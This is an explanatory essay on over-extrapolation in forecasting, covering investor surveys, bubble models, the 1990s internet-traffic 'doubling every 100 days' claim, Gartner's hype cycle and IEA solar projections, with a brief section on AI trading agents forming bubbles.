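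*Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2014) draws on six American surveys conducted between 1963 and 2011. Gallup, the American Association of Individual Investors and the economist Robert Shiller each polled individual investors. The other three surveys covered the chief financial officers (CFOs) of large companies, consumers, and more than 120 investment newsletters. These groups tended to be optimistic at the same times. The correlation between Gallup's investors and the CFOs was 0.77, although the average across all pairs of surveys was only 0.43.

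Investors were most optimistic after the market rose. The return over the past 12 months explained 61% of the variation in Gallup's measure of optimism. Gallup also asked for a percentage forecast in some years, which let Greenwood and Shleifer convert the whole series into expected returns. The highest expected return was 14.3% in January 2000, shortly before technology shares collapsed. The lowest was 3.9% in February 2009, a month before the American market began a long recovery. On average across the surveys, the latest quarter's return influenced expectations about ten times as much as the return four quarters earlier. Earnings growth and unemployment explained little once Greenwood and Shleifer accounted for past returns and the level of share prices relative to dividends.

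The pattern is unusually clear in Gallup's survey. Past returns alone explained only 13% of the variation among the CFOs, 19% among the newsletters and almost none in Shiller's survey. Adding the level of share prices raised these figures to 35%, 24% and 32%.

The extrapolation was also fairly mild. After a 20% rise in the market, the investors Gallup surveyed raised their forecast for the next year by about 1.8 percentage points, so they expected roughly a tenth of the rise to carry over. By contrast, participants in the experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues expected 45% of a value to carry over, even though it was pure noise.

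If investors' expectations were right on average, each extra percentage point of expected return would come with an extra point of actual return. In the Gallup data, each extra point came with about 2 points less over the following year and 7.5 points less over the following three years, relative to safe assets. The one-year figure is too noisy to distinguish from zero, but Greenwood and Shleifer could reject the +1 that accurate forecasts would have produced. The three-year relationship was statistically clear for Gallup and the newsletters, but not for the CFOs or the other two surveys of individual investors. Even for Gallup, 15 years of data contain only five separate three-year periods, so the technology bubble and the 2008 crash strongly influence the result.

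### Whether survey answers are beliefs

Some economists don't trust these surveys. Owen Lamont ranked survey data about expectations just above anecdotes, and John Cochrane warned that answers depend on how people interpret the question. A person who says she expects high returns might mean only that she expects companies to do well. She could still expect low returns if she thinks share prices already reflect the good news.

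Greenwood and Shleifer reply that the questions are explicitly about the stock market, and that CFOs surely know what a market return is. They also found that people put more money into share funds when survey expectations were high, with a correlation of 0.69 for the Gallup survey. This is useful evidence but doesn't settle the matter, because past returns also drive money into funds and could produce the correlation even if people ignored their own forecasts. Among individuals, the link between beliefs and portfolios is surprisingly weak. Researchers often attribute this to inertia, trading costs and inattention (Ouyang and Sui, 2026, *Dissecting AI Trading*).

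### How extrapolation can inflate a price

Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation and bubbles*, built a model in which mild extrapolation produces a bubble. A share pays a single sum at a fixed date, and news about that sum arrives every quarter. In the main version, 30% of traders are fundamental traders, who compare the price with the sum they expect the share to pay. The other 70% are extrapolators, who rely mainly on a "growth signal", a weighted average of past price changes:

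new signal = 0.9 × old signal + 0.1 × latest price change

Extrapolators also compare price with value, as fundamental traders do, but give this comparison a weight of about 10%. Nobody can bet on a fall in price by selling borrowed shares (short selling).

A bubble starts with good news. The news raises the price, the rise increases the growth signal, and the extrapolators want more shares. Their buying raises the price further, which increases the signal again. At first, fundamental traders restrain the price by selling to them. With the numbers above, each dollar on the growth signal then adds about $1.70 to the price. But eventually the share is so overpriced that the fundamental traders have sold everything, and since they can't sell short, they have no further influence. The extrapolators are now trading only with each other, and each dollar on the signal adds $9. (The multiplier is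 the total weight that the remaining traders put on growth divided by the total weight they put on value, which for extrapolators alone is 0.9/0.1.)

The table shows what happens after $1 of good news arrives when only extrapolators are left. All amounts are relative to what would have happened without the news.

| Quarters after the news | Growth signal | Price above true value | Price change in the quarter |
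|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.00 | $0.00 | +$1.00 |
| 1 | $0.10 | $0.90 | +$0.90 |
| 2 | $0.18 | $1.62 | +$0.72 |
| 3 | $0.23 | $2.11 | +$0.49 |
| 4 | $0.26 | $2.33 | +$0.23 |
| 5 | $0.26 | $2.30 | −$0.03 |
| 6 | $0.23 | $2.05 | −$0.26 |
| 7 | $0.18 | $1.61 | −$0.44 |
| 8 | $0.12 | $1.06 | −$0.55 |

The news justified a rise of $1, but a year later the price is up $3.33. The bubble then deflates without any bad news. The signal loses a tenth of its value each quarter, so it keeps its size only if large price rises continue. When the rises become too small, the signal falls and the price falls with it, which lowers the signal further.

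In Barberis and colleagues' main example, four quarters of good news raise the expected payment from 100 to 118. The price rises by more than twice that amount within two years. The fundamental traders leave early in the boom and come back two and a half years later.

The model also explains why people trade so much during bubbles. If all extrapolators were equally enthusiastic, they would have no reason to trade with each other, so Barberis and colleagues let each extrapolator's weight on value vary slightly from quarter to quarter. This matters little in normal times. In a bubble, however, the growth signal is a strong reason to buy and the value comparison a strong reason to sell, so a small change in weights leads to a large trade. The model predicts that trading volume rises after high returns, and Barberis and colleagues found this pattern in four historical bubbles.

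The size of the bubble depends on numbers that are hard to estimate. Barberis and colleagues chose the 0.9 in the growth signal based on survey data, but Greenwood and Shleifer's estimates from the same surveys averaged 0.56, which means that investors forget old returns much faster. In the model, faster forgetting makes bubbles larger but shorter. The model shows that extrapolation could cause bubbles like the historical ones, but Barberis and colleagues leave open whether prices in those episodes were far above value.

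Housing seems to meet the same conditions. Barberis and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Case, Shiller and Thompson, in which American homebuyers' expectations closely followed recent growth in house prices. Betting against houses is also hard, so sceptics can do little more than stay out of the market, like the fundamental traders in the second stage of the model. Homebuyers usually borrow much of the price, which can make both the boom and the collapse larger.

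### Laboratory bubbles that accelerated

In a real market, it is hard to tell whether a price is accelerating because of news or because of traders' expectations. Hommes and colleagues (2008) removed the news. They put people into six groups of six and asked them to forecast the price of an asset, which a computer then set by the rule

price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

where 3 is the dividend and 5% is the interest rate. The asset's true value was 60, and participants had the information to calculate it. But they earned money for predicting the price, not the value, and a forecast that everyone shares nearly comes true under this rule. If all six forecast 100, the price is about 98.

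Bubbles appeared in five of the six groups. *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments* (Hüsler, Sornette and Hommes, 2012) reanalysed the prices and found that they grew faster than exponentially in three groups. The growth rate rose as the price moved further above 60, so this was self-acceleration in the strict sense. Exponential growth bias would have lowered the forecasts only slightly, because participants had to look just two periods ahead. At 10% growth per period, adding instead of compounding lowers a two-period forecast by less than 1%.

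The acceleration was hard to see in the early stages, when growth looked exponential. Hüsler and colleagues illustrate this with two artificial bubbles that both start 60 above the true value. One grows at a constant 10% per period, while the other's growth rate rises slightly as the price rises. After ten periods, they are 155.6 and 156.2 above the true value, and after 23 periods, 537 and 739. Someone who saw only the first ten periods could not tell which bubble was accelerating, even without noise.

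The three groups had only 18 people in total, and the experiment was unusually favourable to bubbles. Participants didn't trade and couldn't lose money on the asset. In a similar experiment that included a computerised trader that pushed the price towards its true value, prices oscillated and no long bubbles formed.

### Analysts' growth forecasts

Rafael La Porta found in 1996 that shares do worse when financial analysts expect the company's earnings to grow quickly over the long term. This is surprising because analysts study individual companies for a living, so they might be expected to extrapolate less than the public. La Porta returned to the finding with Bordalo, Gennaioli and others in *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (2019).

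*The Return of Survey Expectations* (Shleifer, 2019) summarises the results. The tenth of companies with the highest forecasts had usually seen their earnings rise for several years and repeatedly beat analysts' expectations, and analysts had raised their forecasts in response. Earnings then fell short of the forecasts, and analysts lowered them. The tenth with the lowest forecasts had reported disappointing earnings, which then turned out better than analysts had expected. Between 1981 and 2015, shares of the companies with the highest forecasts returned an average of 3% in the year after the forecasts, compared with 15% for those with the lowest.

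Over-extrapolation explains why analysts are too optimistic about the top tenth and too pessimistic about the bottom tenth, because it leads them to expect differences in growth between companies to persist more than they do. Flattering companies for commercial reasons could explain the optimism but not the pessimism. Differences in safety also seem unlikely to explain the gap in returns. Investors accept lower returns on safe shares, but fast-growing companies would have to be so much safer than struggling ones that investors would give up 12 percentage points of return a year.

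### Diagnostic expectations

Bordalo and colleagues don't think that analysts simply extend trends. They explain the forecasts with diagnostic expectations, a theory in which people overweight the outcomes that recent news has made more likely. In symbols,

believed probability ∝ P(after news) × [P(after news) / P(before news)]^d

where P is the true probability of an outcome, d is the strength of the bias and ∝ means "is proportional to". If d = 0, beliefs are accurate. If d is positive, people exaggerate the probability of an outcome when news has raised it, and play it down when news has lowered it.

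Suppose that 5% of all companies will become stars, whose earnings grow by 40% a year, and the rest will grow by 5%. Among companies that have recently grown very fast, 20% will become stars. That is four times the share among all companies, so with d = 1 an analyst judging one of these fast growers gives stardom a weight of 0.20 × 4 = 0.80. She gives ordinary growth a weight of 0.80 × (0.80/0.95) = 0.67. She therefore puts the chance that the company will become a star at 0.80/1.47, or 54%, and forecasts average growth of 24%, while the correct figure is 12%.

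This analyst has correctly learned that fast growers are more likely to become stars, but overestimates how much more likely. The data on companies fit this description. Shleifer reports that the group with the highest forecasts contains an unusual number of "future Googles", but far fewer than the forecasts imply. An investor can't dismiss a high forecast for a particular company just because such forecasts are too high on average.

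The theory of diagnostic expectations fitted the laboratory series of Afrouzi and colleagues badly, because it predicts no overreaction to pure noise. But past growth carries some information about companies, so both diagnostic expectations and a simple habit of extending trends would produce forecasts that are too high. The poor returns on these shares therefore show that people expected too much, but don't show which of the two was the reason.

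### Whether anyone can spot a bubble in advance

The economist Eugene Fama doubts that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts. He points out that if people could, steep price rises should predict poor returns.

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested this on American industries from 1926 to 2014 and on foreign sectors from 1985 to 2014. They looked for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% within a two-year period. According to the investment blog The Irrelevant Investor, which covered an early version of the study, they found 40 such run-ups since 1928, of which 21 ended in a crash and 19 didn't. Health care shares, for example, more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by over 65% a year for three more years, with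 no significant fall until 1981.

Fama was right that average returns were not unusually low after a run-up, but a crash became much more likely, while a further boom did not. Greenwood and colleagues could also use volatility, trading volume, the number of new shares issued and the price's path to partly predict which run-ups would end in a crash.

A person who called every run-up a bubble would therefore have been wrong almost half the time. If the 40 cases were independent, the true crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 68%, but industries often boom together, so the range should be wider.

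This need not conflict with the poor returns on shares with high growth forecasts, because the two studies sorted shares differently. A price can double because the business has become twice as valuable. An extreme growth forecast is a more direct measure of optimism, so it is probably a better sign of over-extrapolation than a steep price rise.

High prices can also be reasonable when growth is very uncertain, because growth compounds. Suppose a company has an equal chance of growing by 0% or 40% a year for ten years. It will end up either the same size or 29 times as large, which averages to 15 times its present size. A company certain to grow by 20% a year would become only 6.2 times as large. An investor who pays more for the first company has made no mistake, but half the time the growth will never come, the price will collapse, and the episode will look like a bubble. An investor with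 exponential growth bias would avoid that loss, but only by undervaluing the company.

Shleifer co-wrote the survey study, the bubble model, the study of analysts and the study of run-ups, so the studies in this area are less independent than one might assume from their number. He says many other researchers have found similar results. *Bubbles for Fama* also partly supports the economist it was written to challenge, which counts in favour of the work.

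### AI agents as traders

AI systems trained on human writing seem to extrapolate too. Ouyang and Sui tested 14 leading language models in a market where every trader was an AI agent. In some sessions, all 20 traders were copies of one model, while in others two models supplied 12 traders each. Each agent started with cash and four shares. Each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, cash earned 5% interest, and a share was worth 14 throughout. In each of 20 periods, the agents wrote down their plans, forecast prices up to ten periods ahead and placed orders.

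The AI agents' forecasts relied too heavily on recent returns, and bubbles formed in some of the markets. During the bubbles, agents wrote about chasing momentum and riding the bubble. Their trades followed their forecasts much more closely than human investors' do, perhaps because inertia and inattention don't affect them. If so, the same amount of extrapolation could move prices more in a market of AI agents than in a market of people.

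But Ouyang and Sui made the bubbles smaller with prompts that discouraged particular biases, and larger with prompts that encouraged them. The agents' behaviour therefore depends partly on their prompts, and firms that use such agents would probably write different prompts. The models' training data may also include accounts of bubbles, including earlier experiments with this design, so an agent may be imitating those accounts rather than forming a mistaken expectation of its own.

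None of this shows whether people expect too much of shares in AI companies. These shares seem to have no long survey record like the one Greenwood and Shleifer had for the whole market, and their prices alone can't replace it, for the reasons above. A better test would be to compare analysts' long-term forecasts for AI companies with later earnings, but that will take years.

### From share prices to AI capability

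Share prices are a special case because investors' beliefs about them affect them directly. If enough investors expect a share to rise, they buy it and it rises, at least for a while. In the Hommes experiment, a shared forecast of 100 produced a price of 98 in the same period. An AI system's score on a test, by contrast, stays the same however optimistic people are about it.

Optimism can affect AI capability through investment. Greenwood and Shleifer found that more companies went public when the investors Gallup surveyed were optimistic (the correlation was 0.60). Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer found that companies' investment plans closely followed their CFOs' forecasts of earnings growth. These forecasts were too optimistic after profitable years, because CFOs expected high profits to persist more than they did. Over-extrapolation can therefore increase spending on chips, data centres and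 research, as it did on cables in the telecom boom of the 1990s. But this spending takes time to have an effect, and it may not produce much progress.

A crash in AI shares would be weak evidence that people had been wrong about AI capability. Existing systems would work as well as before, although later progress might slow as funding became scarce. Rapid technical progress would be equally weak evidence that the share prices were right, since competition could force companies to pass most of the gains on to customers.

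Investment could also mislead people looking for evidence that AI is speeding up its own progress. If optimism makes AI spending grow by a larger percentage each year, the growth rate of capability may rise too, even if AI systems contribute nothing to their own development. Growth would be superexponential, but it would come from investors' willingness to pay, and the acceleration would end when the growth rate of spending stopped rising.

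## Internet traffic in the 1990s

In the late 1990s, telecom companies built networks that could carry far more internet traffic than they would need to for years. Many of them believed that traffic was doubling every 100 days, a claim that officials, executives and journalists repeated. People can measure traffic, unlike the true value of a share, so it is fairly clear how wrong the claim was.

A quantity that doubles every 100 days grows by a factor of 2^(365/100), or about 12.6, each year. After three years it has grown about 2,000-fold, while a quantity that doubles every year has grown eightfold.

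### When the claim was true

*Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001), a paper by two AT&T researchers, estimates the traffic on American backbones, the long-distance links that join smaller networks. Until the end of 1994, the main backbone was NSFNET, which the National Science Foundation funded and measured carefully. Its traffic rose from 1.0 terabyte in December 1990 to 16.3 terabytes in December 1994, almost exactly doubling every year.

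Then the web took off and commercial providers took over the backbone. By December 1996, traffic had reached about 1,500 terabytes a month, 92 times as much as two years earlier. That is a doubling roughly every 112 days, so the claim was nearly right for 1995 and 1996. (The 1994 figure leaves out a little traffic on other backbones, so the true jump was probably slightly smaller.)

In 1997, growth fell back to about a doubling a year. The table compares Coffman and Odlyzko's estimates with two extrapolations from the 1996 figure, all in terabytes a month.

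| December | Estimated traffic | Doubling every 100 days | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 | 3,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 236,000 | 6,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million | 12,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million | 24,000 |

If a forecaster had assumed at the end of 1996 that traffic would double every 100 days, their forecast for the end of 2000 would have been at least 1,000 times too high.

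By the end of 1996, the doubling time of internet traffic had fallen from a year to under four months, mostly because of a rush of new users and uses. It returned to a year once the rush was over. An observer at the end of 1996 could easily have mistaken the faster growth for self-acceleration. A similar question today is whether AI's doubling times have shortened permanently.

The estimates in the table are rough. Coffman and Odlyzko count anything between 70% and 150% a year as "doubling", and their ranges for 1997 to 1999 double exactly, so the ranges may partly reflect an assumed growth rate. Networks that published their own counts provide firmer evidence. Traffic at Telstra, Australia's main telecom company, almost exactly doubled each year from November 1997 to November 2000. Odlyzko reports in *Internet growth* that traffic from the United States to the Swiss academic network SWITCH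 grew by a steady 88% a year from 1996 to early 2001. Traffic grew faster in some places, such as the London Internet Exchange, at about 300%.

One objection is that congested links were holding back much larger demand. In May 1998, the British academic network JANET doubled the capacity of its link to America and, in a press release, cited brisk use of the new capacity as evidence of "suppressed demand". But traffic rose by less than a third in the following days, according to JANET's own statistics. When SWITCH tripled the capacity of its badly congested link later that year, traffic grew faster only briefly.

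### A check that needed no new data

Even without these measurements, anyone could have tested the claim by working out what it implied. Odlyzko did this for the common version in which traffic doubled every three months, or grew 16-fold a year. At that rate, traffic would have grown from the NSFNET figure for late 1994 to almost 17 million times as much by the end of 2000. If the world had 500 million internet users, each would have been using about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most users then had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

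People who believed the claim in 2000 were over-extrapolating from growth in 1995 and 1996. But exponential growth bias may have helped them keep believing it. Someone who adds the same amount each year instead of compounding would think that 16-fold annual growth multiplies traffic by about 91 in six years, which doesn't sound absurd. Compounding correctly would have given her good reason to doubt the rate.

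### How the claim spread

*Growth in the "New Economy"* (Galbi, 2000), by an economist at the US telecom regulator, the FCC, traced the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days to a 1997 white paper by the software company Inktomi. The figure came from UUNET, one of the largest backbone providers, owned by the telecom company WorldCom. The Commerce Department repeated it in April 1998 in *The Emerging Digital Economy*, which also acknowledged that reliable statistics were hard to find. One passage attributed the figure to UUNET, but another stated without a source that traffic "has been doubling every 100 days". The news agency AP then attributed the figure to the government.

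*The size and growth rate of the internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, October 1998) put traffic growth at about 100% a year. This had little effect on claims of much faster growth. In a book published in 2000, the former FCC chairman Reed Hundt wrote, without giving a source, that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999. He was applying to 1999 a rate that had held earlier, for about two years.

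### Traffic or capacity

UUNET's staff were often talking about network capacity rather than traffic. Mike O'Dell, the company's chief scientist, said in a May 2000 talk, *Racing with an exponential*, that its capacity doubled about every four months. He measured capacity by multiplying the length of each link by its speed. On this measure, UUNET's American network grew about sevenfold between mid-1997 and mid-1998, and again in the following year. But as Galbi noted, a network that is extended from 100 miles to 1,000 at the same speed counts as ten times larger, even if it carries no extra traffic.

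O'Dell defended the figure in a November 2000 email, which Soo (2000) forwarded to a mailing list for network engineers. He agreed that traffic doubled every year but argued that capacity had to double every four months to support it. His reason was that any computer might suddenly send data to any other, so every route needed enough capacity.

This could be true while a network is expanding, but it is hard to see how it could last. If capacity grew eightfold a year and traffic twofold, capacity per unit of traffic would rise 64-fold in three years. Data crossing the United States travels a few thousand miles at most, so once the network covers the country, capacity on O'Dell's measure can keep growing faster than traffic only if the links become emptier.

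Odlyzko (2010) accepts that O'Dell and John Sidgmore, another UUNET executive, were mostly talking about their own company's capacity between 1997 and 2001, and that the press and public mistook this for traffic on the whole internet. At one conference, the engineer Bob Lucky asked Sidgmore about traffic and Sidgmore replied about capacity, but neither noticed the mismatch.

However, the misunderstanding doesn't explain everything UUNET's executives said. According to Galbi, Sidgmore said in June 2000 that UUNET's American traffic had grown by 750% a year since 1995. A few months later, Kevin Boyne, the company's chief operating officer, said that "Internet usage" had doubled every three months for five years.

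### Accounts that dispute Odlyzko's

Jessica Yu (2010), an engineer who later worked at UUNET, remembered O'Dell presenting the 100-day figure as a measurement of traffic. She objected that Odlyzko had confused UUNET's traffic with the internet's, but her main objection was that it is unfair to accuse someone of misleading the public if he made a forecast from real statistics that happened to cover an unusual period. In the same discussion, Randy Bush (2010) wrote that most engineers seemed to remember traffic doubling every nine months or every year. Doubling every nine months means growth of about 150% a year, the top of Coffman and Odlyzko's range.

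Larry Roberts, who helped to design the internet's predecessor, estimated that traffic multiplied by 2.7 a year until January 2000, by 3.6 during 2000 and at an annual rate of 4 in the first half of 2001, according to Caslon, an Australian guide to networks. Vint Cerf, another of the internet's designers, thought that growth of 80% to 100% a year was more likely. Even if Roberts was right, traffic doubled every six months at the fastest, much slower than every 100 days.

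### Why few people corrected it

After NSFNET closed in 1995, nobody outside the internet providers could add up the total traffic. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, says the providers wouldn't release their figures and that it took five years for the true growth rate to become public.

In 2010, Odlyzko asked network engineers what they had believed at the time, and summarised their replies. Those who had joined the industry late, especially at small providers, tended to take the claim seriously. Their own traffic was often growing very fast (one business grew 1,000-fold in two years), and they assumed that others were seeing the same. Engineers with longer experience at large networks were sure by the late 1990s that the claim was false, but didn't say so publicly, in some cases because they didn't want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders. These are memories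 from a decade later, but they help explain why the claim persisted even though some engineers could have refuted it.

Companies also had reasons not to correct exaggerated estimates of traffic growth. The backbone provider Genuity worried that if it reported slower growth, people would think it was losing customers to competitors. Managers of AT&T's internet service were telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. At a meeting at the end of 2000, Odlyzko persuaded them that it was only doubling. This was good news for AT&T, because its own traffic was growing about fourfold a year and so its market share was rising. But many at the meeting seemed disappointed, because the belief that they were falling behind had helped them get more money from the company.

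The claim had also been useful in the mid-1990s, when it was true, because it led equipment makers and local telephone companies to expand faster. Providers ran short of capacity in 1997, which contributed to the slowdown in traffic growth. They then built rapidly in 1997 and 1998, which made the old growth rate seem credible just after it had ended.

### From the claim to the cables

Claims of rapid traffic growth led investors to expect a shortage of fibre. James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts in 2000 that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of American fibre couldn't possibly meet demand within the next few years. The stock analyst Jack Grubman called companies that owned bandwidth "good values at any price".

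The result was a glut. Odlyzko, in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, gives these figures for American long-distance networks from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001:

| | Growth over four years |
|---|---|
| Miles of fibre | 5-fold |
| Capacity of each fibre | 100-fold |
| Total potential capacity | 500-fold |
| Demand | 4-fold |

Total demand for long-distance bandwidth grew much more slowly than internet traffic because the internet used only 10% of that bandwidth at the end of 1997. Telephone calls used 45% and grew by 10% a year, while private company networks used the other 45% and grew by 40% a year. At those rates, with internet traffic doubling every year, total demand grows fourfold in four years. If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days instead, total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold, and even a 500-fold increase in capacity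 would have been far too small.

Most of the increase in potential capacity came from better equipment, which could send many colours of light through one fibre. Without it, a fivefold increase in fibre would have roughly matched demand. But the equipment improved partly because people believed that traffic was growing explosively. Coffman and Odlyzko think this belief was perhaps the largest single reason for the burst of innovation and investment in optical networks. Much of the capacity also remained only potential, because companies left many fibres unused.

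Debt and fraud also made the crash worse. Many telecom companies had borrowed too heavily to wait for demand to catch up, which would have taken about seven years even if total demand had doubled every year after 2001. WorldCom had falsified its accounts, but this came out in 2002, when telecom shares had already been falling for about two years. The traffic figures can't show how much of the losses came from debt or fraud, but they are evidence against the idea that a sudden fall in traffic growth set off the crash. Telstra's traffic, for example, kept doubling throughout 2000.

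### Growth that slowed but didn't stop

Telephone companies and most of their suppliers underestimated growth. Around 1990, they expected demand to keep growing at about 10% a year, as telephone calls had. They had some reason for caution. The number of modems in the United States grew by about 60% a year in the late 1960s, a rate that would have produced 200 billion by 2000, but growth slowed to about 30% a year. Internet traffic, however, kept doubling after its spurt ended, and around 2000 the industry expected far too much growth.

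O'Dell subtitled his talk "the dangers of linear thinking in an exponential world". He was right that linear thinking would have left UUNET with a network that was too small in the 1990s. But he also told his audience that the network had grown a millionfold in six years, and that he was planning for it to grow by a further factor of one million to ten million in the next five.

Coffman and Odlyzko did much better. In 1998, they predicted that American data traffic would overtake telephone traffic around 2002, which seems to have been about right. In 2001, they thought internet traffic would probably keep doubling every year for the rest of the decade, while some analysts expected growth to fall to about 50% a year by around 2005. In slides from about 2008, *Internet evolution and misleading networking myths*, Odlyzko put annual growth at 50% to 60% in most places. In *How fast is Internet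 traffic growing* (2008), the network engineer Richard Bennett objects that Odlyzko counted only public data and missed traffic that was moving elsewhere. If growth had slowed as much as the public data suggested, Coffman and Odlyzko had over-extrapolated too, but by a far smaller margin. Ten years of doubling would multiply traffic by about 1,000, compared with 80 for ten years of 55% growth.

Growth has slowed further since. *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025) found that traffic at the exchange points where networks meet grew by 23.4% in 2023 and 16.9% in 2024. At the 2024 rate, traffic takes about four and a half years to double.

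## Hype cycles and solar power

Investors first expected far too much of telecom companies and then abandoned them, while internet traffic kept doubling every year. Gartner, a technology advisory firm, has charted such swings since the mid-1990s and calls the pattern the hype cycle. Official forecasters made the opposite error with solar power by repeatedly expecting the capacity added each year to level off, when it mostly kept growing.

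### Gartner's curve

Gartner divides the life of a new technology into five phases.

| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| Innovation trigger | A breakthrough attracts publicity, often before a usable product exists |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Some early projects succeed, but many fail |
| Trough of disillusionment | Trials disappoint, interest wanes and some suppliers go under |
| Slope of enlightenment | Better versions appear, and more companies learn how to use them |
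| Plateau of productivity | Mainstream adoption takes off |

On the chart, a line climbs steeply to the peak, drops into the trough and then rises gently to the plateau. Gartner's analysts place each technology on the line using surveys and conversations with suppliers and clients. According to Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, 2024* (2024), the height of the line measures expectations, and a technology often takes three to five years to pass through all the phases. The published charts put no units on expectations, so outsiders can't check whether expectations peaked when Gartner placed the technology at the peak.

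Gartner also describes the chart as a picture of "maturity and adoption", which differ from expectations. Fibre-optic networks were in a deep trough in 2002, but the traffic they carried was still growing fast. A technology's place on the curve is therefore weak evidence of whether its performance will keep improving. At most, it suggests that people will soon become disappointed or interested again.

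### Whether technologies follow the curve

*Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) traces the curve to two theories. One is that expectations of something new surge and then collapse, and the other is that technologies develop along an S-shaped curve. Adding the hump of expectations to the S-curve produces a peak, a trough and a plateau. But one curve represents what people hope for and the other what the technology can do, so it isn't clear what their sum would measure.

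To test the curve, researchers have to follow technologies from one year's chart to the next, as Steinert and Leifer did by combining Gartner's reports from different years. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for evidence of hype cycles in Gartner's own records and found inconsistencies.

Counting how many technologies complete the hype cycle is hard, because one that is missing from next year's chart may have failed, merged with another or become too ordinary to list. Gartner acknowledges in *Understanding the Hype Cycle* that some technologies enter the trough and never come out, and that others become obsolete or fold into something else. Counting every disappearance as a failure would understate the share that complete the cycle, and leaving disappearances out would overstate it. Technologies that first appear halfway up the slope are also hard to count, because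 the charts don't show whether they ever had a peak. Without a count that handles these cases, an investor can't use the chart to estimate how likely a technology in the trough is to recover.

The curve can still look convincing because people usually draw it after the event. The blogger David Gerard calls this survivor bias, since successful technologies are all around us and failed ones are easy to forget. Suppose 100 technologies are hyped and then disappoint. Thirty recover and become common, and the other seventy disappear. A historian who later studies the technologies in common use will find a recovery after every trough. But an investor who picked one of the 100 at random during the trough had only a 30% chance of choosing a survivor.

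The peak of a hype cycle can also be identified only in hindsight. A technology that gets three times as much publicity as last year might be at its peak or at the start of a much longer climb. The stages vary too much in length for timing to settle which, since a technology could spend ten years in the trough and still reach the plateau.

The chart may cause some of the pattern it describes. Steinert and Leifer note that it strongly influences the technology strategies and investments of large companies. If companies cut spending on technologies that Gartner placed in the trough, those technologies will probably take longer to recover.

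### Solar outlooks that kept levelling off

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes the *World Energy Outlook* every year. In 2000, according to Energy Bulletin, the IEA expected the world to have 18 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2020. The world later installed about that much in a single year. In the 2018 edition's main scenario, yearly additions declined steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* gives the figures from the 2025 edition.

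| Edition | What the IEA expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 18 gigawatts in total by 2020 | More than 700 gigawatts |
| 2018 (main scenario) | Additions falling to 90 gigawatts a year by 2035 | Roughly 450 to 600 gigawatts added in 2024, depending on how capacity is counted |
| 2025 (two scenarios) | Additions averaging 540 to 650 gigawatts a year to 2035 | Not yet known |

The total for 2020 was about 40 times what the IEA had expected. A fairly modest yearly error can grow that large over 20 years. For example, if a forecaster expects growth of 15% a year and actual growth is 38%, the forecast will be too low by a factor of 38 after 20 years.

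In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey describes how each new edition repeated the error by raising the starting point to match the latest installations, then showing roughly constant additions. If additions grow by 30% a year but each edition projects no growth, the forecast for the following year will be 23% too low every time, and the forecast for five years ahead will be 73% too low, even though each edition starts from new data.

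The IEA's mistake looks more like the trend damping that Harvey and Reimers found in the laboratory than exponential growth bias in the strict sense. Its modellers can presumably compound a growth rate, but they expected the rate to fall quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives another example, in which United Nations projections repeatedly showed falling birth rates flattening out while the actual rates kept falling. All such trends must level off eventually, but forecasters tend to expect this to happen right after their latest data point.

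The lower scenario in the 2025 edition is close to the recent pace of installation, so the IEA may again be expecting additions to stay about level. The IEA has predicted an end to this growth too early before, but that doesn't show when the growth will end, and it could be right this time.

Extending solar power's past growth would also have been a mistake. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) noted that solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year for three decades, while total energy use had grown by 2.6% a year in the long run. If both trends continued, solar would rise from 0.22% of the world's energy to about 8% by 2024 and 20% by 2027. In 2024, solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, which is roughly 3% of all energy if electricity accounts for 40% of energy use, as Farmer and Lafond assume. After 11 years, the extrapolated share was nearly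 three times the actual one.

Farmer and Lafond offered this only as a rough calculation and warned that production tends to depart from exponential growth. But the calculation still contradicts Astral Codex Ten's claim that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year. Solar power grew much faster than official outlooks expected but more slowly than its past trend implied.

### A forecast or a scenario

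The IEA defends its outlooks by saying they contain scenarios, not forecasts. A forecast of solar capacity has to include a guess about future laws and subsidies. The New Policies Scenario, the main scenario in the editions Koomey discusses, instead assumed that governments would carry out the policies they had already adopted or announced. If subsidies are due to expire and no government has promised new ones, solar additions may well level off in such a scenario. The scenario isn't wrong just because governments later do more.

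This distinction is fair, but it probably explains only part of the error. If unexpected policies were the whole explanation, scenarios that assumed stronger policies should have been about right or too high. But pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) reports that even the most progressive scenarios published since 1993 vastly underestimated solar. The IEA has also raised its ambitious scenarios over time. Its 2014 high-renewables scenario had solar supplying 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, up from 11% in an earlier version. By 2024, solar's share had already reached almost half of that 16%.

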